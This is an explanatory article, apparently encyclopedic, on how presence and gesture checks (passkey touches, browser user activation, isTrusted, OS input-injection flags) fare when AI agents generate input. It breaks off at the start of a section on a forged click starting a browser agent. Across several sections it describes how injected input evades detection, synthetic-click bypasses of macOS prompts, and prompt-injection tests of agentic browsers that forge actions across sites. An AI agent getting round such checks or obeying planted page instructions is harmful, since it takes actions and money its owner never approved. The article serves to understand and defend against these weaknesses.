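# User-presence and genuine-gesture checks when AI agents produce the input

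## What a presence check claims to show

Many computer systems require a sign that a person is present before they take an important action. A browser lets a web page open a new window only after a click or a key press. Signing in with a passkey (a cryptographic key that replaces a password) usually ends with a touch on a sensor or security key. Payment pages wait for someone to press Pay, and banks send the customer a request to approve. These are presence checks, and someone treats passing them as evidence that a person acted at that moment. Genuine-gesture checks are a narrower group that tries to establish that the input event itself came from a person and not from a program. An AI agent, meaning a system that operates pages, apps or a whole device towards a goal a person has given it, can produce its own taps, clicks and keystrokes, which raises the question of what a passed check still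 shows.

For example, Mara might tell an agent on her laptop to pay her €84.20 electricity bill and then leave to make coffee. The agent opens the electricity company's site and clicks a link to the bill, which appears in a pop-up window. The browser allows the pop-up because a click came just before it. The company requires a sign-in, so the agent starts one with Mara's passkey and gets through the prompt. It presses Pay. The bank then sends a two-factor request, which the agent finds and approves because Mara's messages also arrive on the laptop. If nothing stops the agent along the way, which on a real machine depends on many details, the bill is paid and four checks have passed while Mara was away from the laptop.

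The relying party is the website or service that receives and checks a sign-in or approval. Here it is the electricity company for the passkey and the bank for the two-factor request, while the browser does its own checking for the pop-up. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term more broadly as an entity that relies on a verifier's statement about who someone is, typically to process a transaction or grant access. The bank cannot see into the kitchen. It receives a message that amounts to "yes" and can only infer from that whether a person acted by hand and what they intended.

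Mara's last step is also a same-device approval, meaning the second factor arrives or is answered on the device where the first was used. A second factor helps because a thief who has the first probably lacks the second. If both are on one laptop, whoever or whatever operates the laptop has both.

### Four claims

People take a passed check to support some or all of the following:

1. An input event occurred. A key went down, or a sensor registered a touch.
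2. A human produced it.
3. It was the right human, the one whose account or money is at stake.
4. That human understood and agreed to this particular act.

Each of these claims needs evidence that the one above it does not supply. It is easy to infer one from another because in ordinary life they tend to be true together, but some can be true while others are false even when no AI agent is involved.

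WHATWG's *User interaction*, a chapter of the HTML standard, counts an event as user input if it is one of a few listed types and the browser has marked it as not made by a page script. The rule does not measure what pressed the key, so a cat stepping on Enter counts. The rule can also exclude human input, since a swipe by a real finger does not activate a page. Ahmed and Medley point this out in *Making user activation consistent across APIs*, Chrome's explanation of its version of the rule, and for that reason call the phrase "user gesture" popular but misleading.

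If Mara's teenage son borrows her security key and touches it, the touch test succeeds, even though he is the wrong person. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind passkeys (WebAuthn for short), defines this test as involving no biometric recognition, PIN or password, so any finger will do. A stronger test, user verification, does require one of these. When it succeeds two or more times with one passkey, the relying party can tell that the same "user" was there each time. But W3C notes that several people may enrol fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN, and it treats them all as the same user, so Mara's son would count as Mara if he knew her PIN.

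The hardest step is inferring from the right person's presence that they agreed, and criminals have exploited this gap for years. text/plain's *browser basics user gestures* (2020), a post on a blog about how browsers work, describes a hostile page that asks the visitor to hold down the Enter key. The page uses that key press to open a pop-up containing another site, with a "confirm transaction" button in position, and the key that is still down confirms the transaction. The right person pressed a physical key but did not agree to the transaction. NIST's entry on cross-site request forgery describes a similar case, in which someone with a bank session open in one window clicks a malicious link in an email and unintentionally authorises a large transfer. The bank may have checked the sign-in correctly an hour before, but that doesn't show that the person agreed to the transfer. The security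 reference from the FIDO Alliance (2022), the industry body that develops passkey technology with W3C, says that to protect against misuse of a signed-in session, the authenticator (the device or program that holds the private key and signs with it) must support confirmation of the individual transaction, and the relying party must use it. So even if Mara's own finger were on the sensor, the passkey step in her example would be evidence about a sign-in but not about the €84.20.

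A check can also provide evidence for a later claim on the list without providing evidence for an earlier one. *What proof of human presence must mean*, an opinion piece by Gervais about agents that ask for approval, imagines a system that receives a successful biometric match before a confidential file goes to an outside adviser, and labels the transfer "human-approved". The match points to the right employee, but an attacker could have replayed or injected the sample with nobody there. The match is then evidence for the third claim but not the second. Gervais also cites the NIST guidelines on face recognition, which require an explicit action, such as tapping a button, before a match counts as intent to authenticate, because a front-facing camera can capture a face during ordinary use of a device. He runs a company in this field and offers no data, but his distinction doesn't really need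 any, since it follows from what each sensor measures. He also acknowledges that even a well-designed process cannot prove understanding or freedom from coercion. It can leave evidence that somebody deliberately confirmed certain terms on a screen, and the fourth claim is best read with that limit in mind.

Standards documents sometimes overstate what a presence check shows. The introduction to W3C's WebAuthn standard describes a passkey sign-in as "proving the presence and consent of the user" who registered the passkey. The same document defines consent as agreement that includes reading and understanding prompts, and defines the presence test as, typically, a simple touch that yields a Boolean result. That result cannot show that someone read a prompt. The introduction is explicitly not a binding part of the standard, but it is presumably the part that most people read. The definition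 of the test also opens with "a user interacts with an authenticator", so the test assumes a human is present and does not establish it. That was a reasonable assumption in 2013 or 2018 for a metal button on a USB stick, but it is a lot to assume when the interaction is a click on a laptop that an agent is operating.

### Who or what produced the input

If no hand produced an event, software almost always did. It matters a great deal which software produced it, and there are four situations to distinguish.

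The oldest source of simulated input is the page script, which can tell the browser to click a button on the page. WHATWG says browsers track user activation, the record that a page has received user input, to keep pages from abusing features that could annoy people, such as pop-ups and phone vibration. Ahmed and Medley refer to "malicious scripts", and in a W3C (2014) bug report Ian Hickson explains that a scripted click is not trusted "so that it can't open popups". The check suits this modest goal. The text/plain post describes it as one of the weakest protections against hostile sites, though the simplest to build. The post also lists what a single gesture can now unlock, including actions that do more than annoy: a page can prompt for a file to upload, or have the password manager fill in a password where the page's code can read it.

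Presence checks are also meant to guard against malware on the device itself. NIST defines "authentication intent", the requirement that the user take some step in the sign-in, as a countermeasure against malware that would otherwise use the device to sign an attacker in without the owner's knowledge. On the WebAuthn mailing list in 2017, Akshay Kumar defended the default presence requirement by saying it assures websites that no malware can get "silent signatures" from the web. Both claims depend on the owner noticing. Malware can still request a signature from the security key, but the key waits for a touch, and a person who sees it blinking for no reason may wonder why. How well this works depends on the machine. Bradley (2023), a WebAuthn contributor, wrote on the same list that the extent to which platforms block malware from direct access to authenticators "varies a lot".

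An agent can also be hijacked. It has to read web pages, emails and the bill itself to work, and an attacker can plant instructions in what it reads. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent mistakes the planted text for an order and carries it out. Suppose a message in Mara's inbox contains an instruction, invisible to her, for any agent reading it to send the €84.20 to a different account. The closest case in the older literature is the forged request in NIST's bank example, where the browser attaches Mara's open session to a request that an attacker wrote. A hijacked agent similarly uses its clicks and Mara's passkey to pursue the attacker's goal.

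In the last situation, an honest agent does what it was told. Mara asked it to pay the bill, and it did.

Designers of presence checks had page scripts and malware in mind. The two kinds of agent fit that picture badly, partly because Hickson and Kumar were writing years before anyone could hand a laptop over to a language model, but also because scripts and malware are intruders. The check relies on the device's owner being at the keyboard, noticing a strange prompt, and not touching the key. Mara has invited her agent in and left the room, so the prompt meant to alert her appears in front of the agent, with no person there to notice it.

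When the honest agent clicks Pay, the second claim is false because no human produced the click, and the third is false as a result. The fourth is more or less true, since Mara did want this company to have this sum. (She did not separately agree to the pop-up, the sign-in, or having something else answer her bank, and it is debatable how much "pay the bill" covers.) When a hijacked agent clicks Pay, the second and fourth claims are both false. The click is the same in both cases, so a check that accepts software input lets both agents through, and a check that reliably rejects it stops both. Even a perfect detector of human hands would therefore not separate the payments Mara wanted from those she did not. It would still be useful because it would require a person to act at that moment. Whether that is worth the trouble is debatable for an €84.20 electricity bill, and the answer is surely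 different for a house deposit.

Gervais also warns that a company may log an action as human-approved when it went ahead under an earlier delegation. He regards both approval and delegation as legitimate, but they produce different evidence, and he wants the log to distinguish them. None of the four checks in Mara's example makes that distinction by itself.

### How far an agent can reach

How many of these checks an agent even gets to touch depends on where it runs.

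The most confined agents run inside one page, such as a shopping assistant that a store builds into its own site. An agent that acts through the page's code can do what a page script can do, and the old browser rules apply to it mostly as written. It cannot read Mara's messages or press a button on her bank's site.

An agent that controls the whole browser can switch tabs, so it could fetch a code from webmail in one and type it into another. Such agents often use an automation library, a set of ready-made commands that let a program control a browser. The agents studied in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) use *Playwright*, a common one. These agents ordinarily can't control anything outside the browser, including a passkey prompt displayed by the operating system.

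Device-wide reach removes that advantage. *ActReal* (2026), a paper on phone agents, cites Android Computer Control and Google's Gemini as systems that can already perceive and operate other apps. It also cites an analysis of the Doubao Mobile Assistant, which found that a system-level agent can use privileged permissions, hidden system functions and virtual displays to observe other apps and inject input into them. A virtual display is a screen that exists in software, so an app can run on it without the owner seeing anything on the physical screen. This weakens any check that relies on her noticing. Mara's agent has device-wide reach, which is why it could reach the bank's request on her laptop.

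Some agents drive a browser on a cloud server, away from Mara's fingerprint sensor and phone, so the second factor is again out of their reach unless she forwards the code. Delitz (2025), writing for the passkey vendor Corbado, says it is technically impossible by design for server-side agents to use passkeys directly, because they cannot trigger the operating system's PIN or biometric step. That sounds right for the passkey on Mara's laptop, but it is too strong a claim about passkeys in general. W3C allows an authenticator to be ordinary software and to keep its keys on a server. If Mara stored a passkey with such a service, the agent and the authenticator could both run in a data centre. The authenticator would still have to test user presence for the relying party, but W3C says only that this test is "typically" a touch and that other methods may exist.

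## How software produces taps and clicks, and what marks they carry

When Mara presses Pay on a touchscreen with her own finger, the press passes through several layers before it reaches the electricity company. The sensor produces electrical readings where her finger touches the glass. A driver, the software that runs the touchscreen hardware, turns those readings into positions and times. The operating system finds the window at that position and passes the event to the program that owns it. If that program is a browser, it finds the part of the page under the finger and creates an event object, which holds data that the page's code can read. The page's code then sends a request over the network. The company's server receives only that request, which contains data from the earlier steps only if the page's code includes it.

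Software can insert input at any layer, and the layers above then process it as usual. An agent that inserts a click at the operating system needs no finger, sensor or driver, and the browser still finds the button and creates the event. The input can be distinguished from physical input higher up only if the layer where it entered attaches a mark and each later layer passes that mark on. This information is called input provenance.

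### Marks inside the browser

The mark web developers know best is isTrusted, a true-or-false property that browsers attach to every event. The developer reference page *Event* defines it as true when the browser generated the event, including events that result from a script calling a built-in function, such as the one that moves the keyboard focus. It is false when a script created the event and sent it to the page. The built-in click function is an exception. When a script calls it, the browser generates the event but marks it false.

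That exception exists to stop pop-ups, as Ian Hickson explained in the bug report mentioned in the last section, *isTrusted in the events generated by the methods* (Michalski, 2014). Michalski had asked why the other functions were treated differently, since a page could not tell whether a script had called them. Hickson answered that in those cases the browser really does what the event reports. When a focus event fires, for example, the focus has moved, whatever caused it. So a trusted event accurately reports something the browser did, but carries no information about who wanted it. Another participant had remembered trusted events as the ones that respond to user input, which is probably what most people would guess from the name.

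Michalski proposed a more detailed field that page scripts could not alter. It would have had separate values for events constructed by a script, events resulting from a script's function call and, if anyone needed it, events coming directly from a user. The proposal was not adopted. Hickson closed some remaining ways for scripts to open pop-ups and left isTrusted with its two values.

Chrome did not yet have the isTrusted property when Buchanan (2015) proposed adding it in *Intent to Implement and Ship*. He wrote in the summary that it would be true when a user action generated the event. Rick Byers, a colleague on the project, called the name confusing and said that "isNotDispatchedByScript" would match the standard better. The Chrome engineers rejected another participant's suggestion that a shop's page could check isTrusted before acting on its Purchase button, to stop a hostile script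 on the same page from pressing it. Adam Barth argued that a hostile script can rewrite the environment in which the check runs. Boris Zbarsky corrected him on one point, since the standard does not allow the property to be altered on a genuine event, but agreed with his conclusion. A hostile script can replace the function through which the page receives its events and supply invented objects, so the page cannot be sure that it is looking at a real event.

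Browser extensions, however, can rely on the property, because they run in what Chrome calls an isolated world, a separate environment that the page's scripts cannot rewrite. Buchanan wanted it for one such extension, Password Alert. The check is also useful only if code performs it and acts on the result. A scripted click on a link still follows the link, because the events specification keeps that behaviour for old websites. If Mara's agent were a shopping assistant inside one page, its clicks would have isTrusted set to false, but most of them would still work.

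An agent that controls the whole browser can avoid even this mark. Browsers have interfaces, mainly for testing and debugging, that let outside programs operate them. Chrome has the DevTools Protocol, and WebDriver is a standard interface that works across browsers. React Native, a project for building phone apps, publishes a copy of the DevTools Protocol reference, which includes a command that "dispatches a mouse event to the page". The browser, not a page script, creates that event on the outside program's instruction, so by the definition above isTrusted is true.

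The program that issues the command also supplies the physical details that a page can read. It can specify whether a key press came from the numeric keypad or from the left or right side of the keyboard. In the definition file from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, a simulated touch has a contact area whose radius defaults to 1.0 unless the program sets another value.

### Marks inside the operating system

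The Windows function SendInput lets a program add key presses, mouse movements and clicks to the input stream. A Microsoft developer blog describes it as "just a backdoor into the same input mechanism" that keyboard and mouse drivers use. The window that receives such a click does not have to cooperate.

Windows does mark these events, however. Microsoft's *LowLevelKeyboardProc callback function* describes two sources of keyboard input, the local keyboard driver and software calls, and calls input from the second "injected". A desktop program can check for injection by installing a hook, which is code that Windows runs on each input event as it comes in. Microsoft's *MSLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* describes the injection flag for mouse events, and its *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* describes the one for keys. A second flag shows whether the injecting program ran at a lower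 integrity level, a rank that Windows gives each running program, with administrators' tools above ordinary applications.

Since Windows 8, a program can also check where an input message came from. Microsoft lists four possible results: unidentified, injected by an application, injected by the system, and hardware. The "hardware" result covers input from devices and also from programs that have the UIAccess attribute in their manifest, the file that declares a program's properties to Windows. It does not show which of the two produced the input. Assistive programs such as on-screen keyboards use UIAccess to operate the windows of other programs.

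If Mara's agent uses SendInput to press Pay in her browser, Windows flags the click as injected, and a security program on the laptop could read that flag. The browser finds the button at the click's location and generates an event. The event's only provenance mark is isTrusted, which can't record that the operating system flagged the click as injected, so the page gets the value true. The electricity company's server then receives the same request as if Mara had clicked the button herself.

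On a Mac, a program can learn somewhat more. *A Subtle Code-Signing Issue*, a 2019 set of slides by the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle, shows developers how to find out which running program sent a click, under which user account, and whether the system's state field is zero, which marks the click as synthetic. The slides recommend that security tools ignore clicks from untrusted senders. These marks are available to desktop programs but not to web pages.

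One participant in the Chrome discussion reported a colleague's opinion that Android, as of 2015, had no way to distinguish programmatic input from a user's. The participant had hoped to set isTrusted based on that distinction. Byers said he would not want that even if it were possible.

Android has since added a different kind of check. *Add verifyInputEvent api to InputDispatcher*, a 2020 code change, defines a way to ask the dispatcher, which delivers input to apps, whether an event came from it. Each event can carry a code that the dispatcher computes with a secret key from the event's contents, including its time, position and kind of device. If an app invents an event or alters one before passing it on, the code does not match and the check returns nothing. The 2020 change added the interface but not the working check, and the feature became public in version 30 of Android's programming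 interface. *VerifiedInputEvent* says developers should regard the verified data as trusted, while *VerifiedMotionEvent*, the page on touches, adds that most applications do not need it.

This check is strong but narrow. It detects when one app misreports the user's actions to another. But programs can inject input through the dispatcher if they run as the all-powerful root user or hold a special permission, and an event injected this way would presumably verify like any other. None of the verified fields in the 2020 version records that a program injected the event. The privileged phone assistant in the last section would be one of the programs Android has allowed to inject input.

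### Below the operating system

Input that enters further down the chain carries fewer marks. Windows defines input as "injected" when it comes from a software call rather than the local driver. A virtual input device is a driver with no hardware behind it, so that definition would not lead Windows to flag its events. Installing a driver normally requires administrator rights, which keeps out casual intruders but not necessarily an agent that the owner has set up.

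Remote desktops complicate matters because the person typing is at a different computer. When somebody in Leeds presses a key, a program on a computer in Lisbon has to reproduce the press by one of the routes above. If it uses SendInput, Windows in Lisbon will mark the press as injected even though a person made it. A virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, can produce the opposite error. Its operating system treats the simulated keyboard and mouse as hardware, so input that software sends through them can arrive without the injected mark. An agent on a cloud server may well be working on such a machine.

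Finally, a motor with a suitable tip can press a touchscreen or the button on a security key. The sensor registers contact, and every later layer correctly treats the event as physical input. No layer records what kind of object made contact, so the event carries no mark of automation. The method is slow and someone has to set it up, so it is an unlikely way to steal from strangers, but an owner can easily use it to automate her own device, and can just as easily let an agent control the motor.

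These conclusions follow from how the layers fit together, and a particular remote-desktop or virtual-machine product may add a mark of its own.

| Route | Where it enters | Mark that survives | Who can read it | What the mark leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page script | In the page | isTrusted false on invented events and scripted clicks; true on some other events that a script causes | The page, and more dependably a browser extension | Whether the page's own assistant or a hostile script did it |
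| Browser automation (DevTools Protocol, WebDriver) | In the browser | isTrusted true, the same as for a person | The page | That a program gave the order |
| Assistive software | In the operating system | Windows: "hardware" if the program has UIAccess. Mac: sender and synthetic state | Desktop programs | Whether a person directed this particular click |
| Injection call | In the operating system, beside the drivers | Windows: "injected". Mac: as above. Android: probably a valid signature | Desktop programs; on Android, apps that request the check | Who told the program to inject, and why |
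| Virtual input device | At the driver | Probably none | Nobody | That no hardware exists |
| Remote desktop | On the distant machine, by one of the routes above | Depends on the route | Programs on the distant machine | Whether a person is at the other end |
| Virtual machine | Beneath the operating system inside it | Probably none inside; the input looks like hardware | Nobody inside | That the keyboard is simulated |
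| Mechanical presser | Before the sensor | None | Nobody | That no finger made contact |

A remote server does not read these marks directly. The page or app can forward them, but the server then relies on code running on the device whose input is in question.

### Filters at sensitive prompts

An operating system can also block synthesized input rather than just mark it. On Windows, SendInput can reach only applications at an equal or lower integrity level, so an ordinary program cannot click inside a tool running as administrator. When this rule blocks the input, the function does not report it as the cause. The rule makes little difference for Mara, because her browser and her agent are both ordinary programs and probably run at the same integrity level.

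When a program tries to access something sensitive on a Mac, such as the computer's location or the passwords in the keychain (the Mac's password store), macOS asks the owner to click Allow or Deny. *Synthetic Reality* (Objective-See, 2018), a self-published post by Wardle, describes how malware got past these prompts by clicking them itself. One such program, FruitFly, was more than ten years old when researchers discovered it in 2017. Another, the adware Genieo, installed itself as a browser extension by clicking Allow. In every case the attacker's program was already running on the Mac and the prompt was the last obstacle.

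Apple responded by filtering synthetic clicks on certain prompts. macOS checked whether the program that sent the click had "assistive access", a permission the owner must grant by hand in the settings. Wardle found two ways past this check, both of which made the operating system the recorded sender. The first used Mouse Keys, a feature for people who need to operate the pointer from the keyboard. A program could have the system turn a key press into a click, and even protected prompts accepted the click because it came from the system. In the second, which he says he found by accident while testing Apple's fix for the first, a program sent faulty input, and the system became the recorded sender when it corrected that input. This let a program approve the loading of a kernel extension, which is code that runs at the core of the operating system. Other prompts, including those for location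 and contacts, accepted synthetic clicks unfiltered.

The account is Wardle's own, but Apple (2017) confirmed the first flaw in a security notice, which said that a malicious application could extract keychain passwords with a synthetic click. Apple said it had addressed this "by requiring the user password when prompting for keychain access". It stopped treating the click as evidence and asked for something the malware did not have, rather than trying to filter out synthetic clicks more effectively.

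Objective-See also reported that a program could wait until the owner stopped using the Mac and then dim the screen until it looked switched off. Prompts on the dimmed screen still accepted clicks, but an owner sitting nearby would not have seen them.

In 2018 Apple went further with macOS Mojave, which ignored all synthetic clicks unless the owner had explicitly given the sending program permission. Wardle approved but noted that the change probably broke many legitimate applications. Apple seems to have shared this concern, since it kept a list of older applications that could still send clicks. A year later Wardle showed that macOS checked who had signed a listed application but not whether anyone had since altered it, so a tampered copy of the VLC media player passed. The Hacker News (2019) reported that the flaw was in how macOS verified the listed applications, and SecurityWeek's *Hackers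 Can Bypass macOS Security Features With Synthetic Clicks* reports that an attacker could exploit it only from the Mac itself. According to the slides, Apple has since mitigated the problem, so none of these flaws is evidence about Macs today.

Each of the three filters sorted programs into permitted and forbidden senders, and each attack got a forbidden program into the permitted group. Repairing those flaws doesn't stop Mara's agent if she has given it permission to control the Mac, because it is then already in the permitted group. The password that Apple asked for in 2017 would still stop the agent, unless she has told it her password or left the password somewhere it can read.

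Android's verified flags for touches address a separate danger, in which a real person is tricked into touching the wrong thing. A hostile app can draw its own window over another app, so that a person who means to press "Play" presses whatever lies beneath. In the 2020 version of Android's check, the system verifies only two flags on a touch, which show whether another window wholly or partly covered the one that received it. An app can read these flags and discard the touch if its window was covered. The flags are evidence about whether the person could see what they were agreeing to, the fourth claim in the last section. An agent's tap on an uncovered window would leave both flags unset, just as a person's would.

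### Synthesized input with a person behind it

The main reason not to refuse all synthesized input where money or passwords are involved is that doing so would lock people who use assistive software out of their own bank accounts. A person who cannot use a touchscreen may operate a phone with switch control, where the software highlights the items on the screen one after another and a single large button selects the highlighted one. Another person may use voice control and say "tap Pay". In both cases a human acted at that moment, but software produced the tap.

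Assistive tools and malware can use the same routes to produce input. Sophos News' *Synthetic clicks and the macOS flaw Apple can’t seem to fix* (2019) says the synthetic clicks that Wardle exploited exist "in the interests of accessibility". On Windows, Microsoft's *INPUT structure (winuser.h)* says the data structure behind SendInput also supports handwriting and voice recognition. A filter that dropped all injected input would drop dictated text along with malware's keystrokes, so operating systems make exemptions. The Mac has assistive access, and Windows reports input from UIAccess programs as hardware input.

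However, it is hard to exempt assistive software without also exempting agents. A screen reader with voice control and Mara's agent both read the screen and operate it for the owner, so they need the same permissions. An operating system could review each program that applies for the exemption and admit only those that serve disabled people, but some disabled people would like an agent to pay their electricity bill, and that agent would be assistive software for them.

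The two uses do differ in how much a person does for each tap. With switch control, somebody presses the button for each selection. With voice control, somebody names the thing to tap. Mara gave one instruction, and her agent derived a long series of clicks from it. Many cases fall in between, such as a voice command that fills in a whole form. None of the marks above records how much the person did. Even the richer field that Michalski suggested, with a value for events that come directly from a user, would have required someone to decide whether a switch press counts as direct. The switch user's software could report the press as well as the resulting tap, but an agent with the same permissions could presumably report a press that never happened, unless the switch had its own protected connection to whatever checks it.

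By asking for a password, Apple avoids having to determine where a click came from, but entering one takes some people much longer than others. An eight-character password takes a couple of seconds to type on a keyboard, while someone using a single switch has to wait for the highlight to reach the right key eight times.

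## Browser rules that require a recent user action

Browsers use the user activation rule in WHATWG's HTML standard to decide whether a page can open a pop-up. The rule compares timestamps to check whether input arrived recently enough, but it doesn't record who or what provided that input. For example, if an AI agent clicks a link to an electricity bill, the browser can allow the bill to open in a pop-up.

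### How a browser records activation

The browser stores the time of the last qualifying input separately for each window and each frame (a page embedded in another page, as many adverts are). The comments in *useractivation.rs*, a source file in the open-source browser engine Servo, contain the standard's definitions. The last activation timestamp starts at positive infinity, meaning the window has never had qualifying input. The browser sets it to the current time when such input arrives, and to negative infinity once a page has used up the activation.

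MDN's reference page *Transient activation* lists the input that qualifies: pressing a key (except Escape and the browser's own shortcuts), pressing a mouse button, and lifting a finger or stylus from the screen. Moving the mouse or turning its wheel does not qualify, since a person may do either without intending to interact with the page. The event's isTrusted property must also be true. A mouse click qualifies when the button is pressed, and the browser updates the activation timestamp before the page's code receives the event.

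Two tests use the timestamp, L. The current time is t, and d is the transient activation duration, a constant that each browser chooses.

- The window has sticky activation if t ≥ L.
- The window has transient activation if L ≤ t < L + d.

WHATWG expects the transient activation duration, the time after a user action during which a page can use features that require one, to be at most a few seconds, so that people may be able to connect what the page does with what they just did. Rousso (2022), in *increase transient activation duration to 5s*, asked for five seconds in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, to match other browsers, and the project marked the request as fixed.

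With d at five seconds, a page that keeps trying to open pop-ups gets these results:

| Time (s) | What happens | L afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The page loads | +∞ | No activation |
| 1.0 | The page tries to open a pop-up | +∞ | Refused: 1.0 is less than +∞ |
| 10.0 | The visitor presses the mouse button | 10.0 | Transient activation until 15.0 |
| 10.2 | The page opens a pop-up | −∞ | Allowed: 10.0 ≤ 10.2 < 15.0 |
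| 10.3 | The page tries to open a second pop-up | −∞ | Refused: 10.3 is not less than −∞ + 5 |
| 20.0 | The visitor presses the button again | 20.0 | Transient activation until 25.0 |
| 25.4 | The page tries to open a pop-up | 20.0 | Refused: the activation has expired |

The second pop-up fails, although only 0.3 seconds have passed since the click, because opening the first one consumed the activation. Sticky activation, which records that the page has had input at some point, remains at 10.3 seconds because consumption sets the timestamp to negative infinity, and any time is later than that. If the page waits until the user has clicked twice, it can still open only one pop-up, because the timestamp holds a single time and the later click overwrites the earlier one. Ahmed and Medley call this fusing.

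The refusal at 25.4 can also affect a legitimate page. WebKit's *The User Activation API* describes a person who presses a Share button for a large file. If the download takes too long, the activation expires and sharing fails. WebKit had no solution when it published the article.

A click activates only some of the frames on a page. If a newspaper's page contains an advert from another company, a click on the article activates the newspaper's window and any frames from the newspaper's own site, but not the advert. A click on the advert activates both the advert and the newspaper's page around it. When any frame uses up the activation, the browser clears it in every frame of the tab. WHATWG chose to make consumption reach more frames than activation does because a hostile site could otherwise nest many frames and get a pop-up out of each one from a single click. A page can also give a frame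 the right to do something that requires activation. Mozilla's *Implement Capability Delegation* describes this feature, with going full screen as its example, and notes its release in Chrome 100.

Chrome Platform Status' *Intent to Ship* (2025) announced that, in Chrome 142, sticky activation would carry over when a page navigates to another page on the same site. This lets an on-screen keyboard, for example, appear without a new tap. Chrome excluded reloads, the back button and typed addresses because carrying activation over in those cases interfered with some of the browser's protections against abuse. A page can therefore have sticky activation before anyone has interacted with it.

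### What activation unlocks

In the 2018 discussion below, Ahmed counted around thirty features in Chrome's code that depend on activation. Some need only sticky activation. WebKit mentions audio played by a page's code, and MDN's *Sticky activation* gives the example of stopping frames from other sites from running such features as soon as the page loads. Most need transient activation. A page needs it to share something through the device's share menu or to keep the screen from going dark, and text/plain also lists taking the window full screen, writing to the clipboard, asking for a file to upload and launching another program. Opening a pop-up, opening the share menu, asking for permission to send notifications and opening the browser's own payment window all consume the activation.

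The WHATWG HTML Standard defines a separate record of user input for features that affect the back button. The record does not expire, but a page can use it only once per input, which makes it harder for a site to trap someone who is trying to leave.

These rules protect a visitor from pages that act without being asked while they are idle or only reading. During the 2018 discussion, Boris Zbarsky, speaking for Firefox's interests, described the goal as the safety and convenience of users and did not mention establishing that a human was present.

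The rule covers only browser features, which leaves out most actions a person would call important. When a user clicks an ordinary Pay button, the browser sends a request to the shop's server whether or not the window has activation, unless the shop uses the browser's payment window. A site can add its own condition, because page code can read two true-or-false values for transient and sticky activation, but these give only the results of the two tests above.

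The browser also does not connect a click to what the page does with it. In older versions of Chrome, code that ran because of a click carried a token, and only code with the token could use a restricted feature. *Intent to Ship* (Ahmed, 2018) announced the design that replaced tokens with a record for each frame. Matt Giuca, another Chrome engineer, called it "fundamentally broken" that code with no connection to the click could now use the activation, and he pointed to a real site that had begun to do so by accident. Ahmed replied that a visitor who clicks two buttons cannot tell which click produced a later prompt, and that sites could already pass tokens around. That is a fair answer for pop-ups, but under the new design a click anywhere in the page, even on blank space, allows the page to use whichever restricted feature it tries next.

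### When an agent clicks

Every row of the table also applies when Mara's agent replaces the visitor, provided its clicks arrive through the browser's automation interface or the operating system, which makes them trusted. Clicks from a shopping assistant that runs as a script inside the page don't count as user activation. Scrolling alone doesn't count either.

WebKit's developers have deliberately granted user activation to some automation. Nguyen (2023), in *[user-activation] Fix html/user-activation/activation-trigger-pointerevent.html WPT*, reported that the engine did not follow WHATWG's list of qualifying events. The developers withdrew their first fix because it caused a fault elsewhere. Abrar Rahman Protyasha then wrote a replacement, added to the engine in September 2024, that lets certain web automation scripts run with user activation without a blanket policy for all of them.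 This was sensible because such automation is mostly used to test websites, but it shows that "user activation" does not always require an action by a person.

A hostile page only has to get an agent to click somewhere on it to gain user activation. It doesn't need to hijack the agent, because in the course of ordinary tasks agents dismiss cookie notices, follow "read more" links and close boxes that cover the text.

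The immediate gain for the page is small. Mara loses little if a pop-up opens on a laptop that nobody is watching, and the rule was meant to prevent annoyance, which hardly arises when the visitor is a program. Writing to the clipboard is more serious. If the agent had copied the electricity company's account number, the page could replace it with another, and the agent might paste the wrong one into a payment form. When a page requests a file, something still has to choose it, but an agent with access to the whole device can do that if the page's text persuades it to.

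The short duration of a user activation also loses part of its purpose when an agent does the clicking. It gives a person the chance to notice that clicking "read more" opened a casino advert, and to leave. An agent might just close the new window, and whether it becomes more suspicious of the site depends on how its developer built it.

### Forged actions across sites

A hijacked agent can do much more than open pop-ups, because the owner is usually signed in to other sites. The browser's same-origin policy normally stops a page from reading or changing a page from a different site. If Mara has her bank open in one tab and a hostile page in another, the hostile page's code cannot read or change the bank's page. The policy does not confine an agent working in both tabs in the same way, because the agent is not page code.

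Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They built their own test pages and asked each agent to type into a text box. They also put instructions on a page and told the agent to take any actions the page specified. They were most concerned here about what they call cross-origin action forgery, in which one site uses the agent to act on another, for example by filling out and submitting a form. The attack requires an agent that can act on pages and an injected instruction that gets past the agent's defences.

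| Agent | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page instructed it | Forged action possible if an injection succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini (Auto Browse) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes, except passwords | No | Yes |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | Not found |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | Not found |
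| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | Not found |

The third column is weaker evidence of both vulnerability and resistance than it may look. The user had told the agent to obey the page, which makes prompt injection easier, so the one success is little evidence of how Atlas would treat a hidden instruction. The other three refused because of how their developers had trained the models, not because they were unable to act. Roesner and Kohlbrenner regard this kind of defence as an arms race, and they did not try to write sophisticated injections.

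The researchers also did not complete a forgery. They came closest with Claude for Chrome, when a frame from one site contained an instruction about the page around it, which belonged to another site. Claude asked for confirmation, the researcher gave it, and Claude inserted a line of text into the outer page. On Atlas, they did steal data between sites, using a simplified injection. OpenAI, which makes Atlas, declined their report because it lacked a full prompt injection attack. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses, and the other three vendors had not replied when the paper appeared.

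The fourth column therefore shows how much depends on the model. In four of the seven, the researchers found nothing in the browser's structure that would stop the forgery once the model accepted the instruction. Some vendors add limits outside the model. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from certain sensitive sites, including banks, and Google restricts its agent to sites related to the task, though the researchers could not tell how Chrome chooses them.

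The activation rule does not protect against forged actions. Its limits on spreading activation between frames prevent a hostile page from using a click that a person made elsewhere, but a hijacked agent can go to the other frame or site and click there. If the browser treats the agent's clicks as trusted, it grants activation to that page directly, as it would for a person's click. If the forged action is an ordinary form submission, the page doesn't need activation at all.

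### A forged click that started an agent

A click can also start an agent. Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* reports that Anthropic released Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its Claude model operate web pages, as a beta in December 2025.

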